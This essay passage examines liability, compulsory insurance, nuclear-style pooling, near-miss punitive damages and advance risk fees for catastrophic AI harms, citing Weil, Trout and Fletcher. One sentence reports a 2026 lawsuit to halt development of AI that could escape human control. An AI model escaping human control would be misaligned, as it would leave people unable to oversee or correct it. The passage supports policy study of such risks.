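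Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would save the public $10 billion on average (1 per cent of $1 trillion). But the company can't lose more than $100 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $1 billion in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $3 billion, the public would want the company to buy it, but the company would save money by refusing. A company may still buy it out of concern for the public, but liability alone doesn't give it enough reason to.

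The obvious remedy is to require AI companies to carry insurance, as many countries already require of drivers. An insurer that faces a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion claim has to charge at least $100 million. If the AI company halves the risk, it can ask to pay half as much. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's tests, and victims could be paid even if the company went bankrupt.

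But insurers can run out of money too. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. A trillion-dollar disaster would exhaust it. Insurers also have little past data for pricing such a risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. Compulsory insurance would probably work well for accidents that cost millions or low billions of dollars, but badly for the disasters that worry people most.

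The nuclear industry offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plants carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every reactor operator contributes. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion. An AI version would give each company a reason to watch its rivals' safety, because it would have to help pay for their mistakes. But the Fukushima accident in Japan cost roughly ten times as much as the American scheme could pay.

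### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests collecting some of the damages for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. He would allow this even if nobody had been malicious or reckless.

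Suppose a release carries a 0.1 per cent chance of the trillion-dollar disaster and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss. The company could pay only $100 billion after the disaster, so $900 billion would go unpaid. On average, that is $900 million per release (0.1 per cent of $900 billion). To make the company face this cost, a court would have to charge it $9 billion for a near miss, because only one release in ten has one. The company can afford $9 billion, so the charge would give it a reason to reduce the risk of the disaster.

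The sum depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If it were 0.01 per cent, the right charge would be about $900 million, and if it were 1 per cent, $90 billion. Juries would have to guess within that range. A company would also pay nothing if its system failed disastrously without warning, and a company that did have a near miss would have a $9 billion incentive to hide it. Weil's proposal therefore needs strict reporting duties and protection for employees who speak up.

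American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the near miss did $50 million of damage, a $9 billion award would be 180 times the compensation. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, so the case offers limited support for such an award against a company that acted in good faith.

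Cristian Trout proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government charge AI companies a fee for these risks in advance, based on surveys of experts. The companies would pay whether or not a near miss happened, so they would gain nothing by hiding one. The experts would also be guessing, but they could revise their estimates each year, whereas a jury gives one verdict on one accident. However, some of the experts would work for the companies that pay the fee, which would give them a reason to guess low.

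Neither proposal can compensate anybody for extinction, and each can make it less likely only if a company responds to the price. Some campaigners want courts to act before any harm occurs. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that nonprofits sued five AI companies in California on 12 November 2026 to freeze the development of AI that could escape human control.

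### Whether a blameless company should pay punitive damages

Punitive damages condemn the defendant, as punishments do on Feinberg's account, so a court that awarded them against a company it believed blameless would condemn it unfairly. An economist might answer that condemnation isn't their purpose. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998, using the same arithmetic as Coffee did for fines, that punitive damages should make up for the harms a wrongdoer never has to pay for, regardless of anyone's motives.

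This is a good argument for charging the company the money, but it doesn't justify calling the charge a punishment. Weil's proposed charge is closer to an insurance premium that the company pays late. A legislature could create such a charge openly, set out how to calculate it, and keep "punitive damages" for companies and people who deserve condemnation. An individualist could then support the charge, since it would imply nothing about guilt.

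A fair version would also change who gets the money, because the victim of a $50 million accident has no special claim to $9 billion for a disaster that threatened everyone. Indiana already sends three-quarters of any punitive award to the state. Money from near misses could similarly go into a fund for future victims or safety research.

A careful company still exposes people to risk, and if a disaster happened, they could never collect most of what it owed them. This is a reason to charge the company for the risk, even if it objects that no harm has happened. It would have a stronger objection if the charge ignored its precautions, so the charge should fall when the risk does.

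### Who finally pays, and why them

As with a large fine, people end up bearing the cost. If only one AI company has to pay, its rivals can undercut any price rise, so its shareholders bear most of the loss. If strict liability applies to every AI company, they can all raise their prices, and customers pay more. An insurer spreads the loss over its other policyholders, but it usually can't do this with punitive damages in California, where the law forbids insuring against them.

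A common defence of this outcome is that people who profit from a risk should pay for the harm it does. This fits the Duluth case, in which the owner kept a valuable ship and left someone else with a broken dock. It also fits investors, who chose to put money into a dangerous business. If the price of a chatbot includes the cost of the injuries it causes, customers can also decide whether it is still worth buying.

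However, benefiting from a risk is not enough reason to make someone pay for the harm. A patient whose doctor uses an AI system to diagnose her benefits from the risk, and so might everyone whose medicines become cheaper, but it would be strange to bill them after a disaster. Any passengers on the Reynolds would also have benefited from staying at the dock, but nobody would have asked them for the $500. The owner was different because its crew controlled the ship and chose to put the dock at risk.

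The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed another condition in 1972. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, so he thought it fair for each to bear the losses that careful driving doesn't prevent. A reservoir owner exposes the mine below to a risk that the miners don't impose on him. An AI company is more like the reservoir owner, because most of the people it endangers pose no comparable danger to it, never agreed to the risk and can do little to reduce it. That is a good reason for the company to pay even if all its staff took care, and for the money to come first from the investors who own it and expect to keep the profits.
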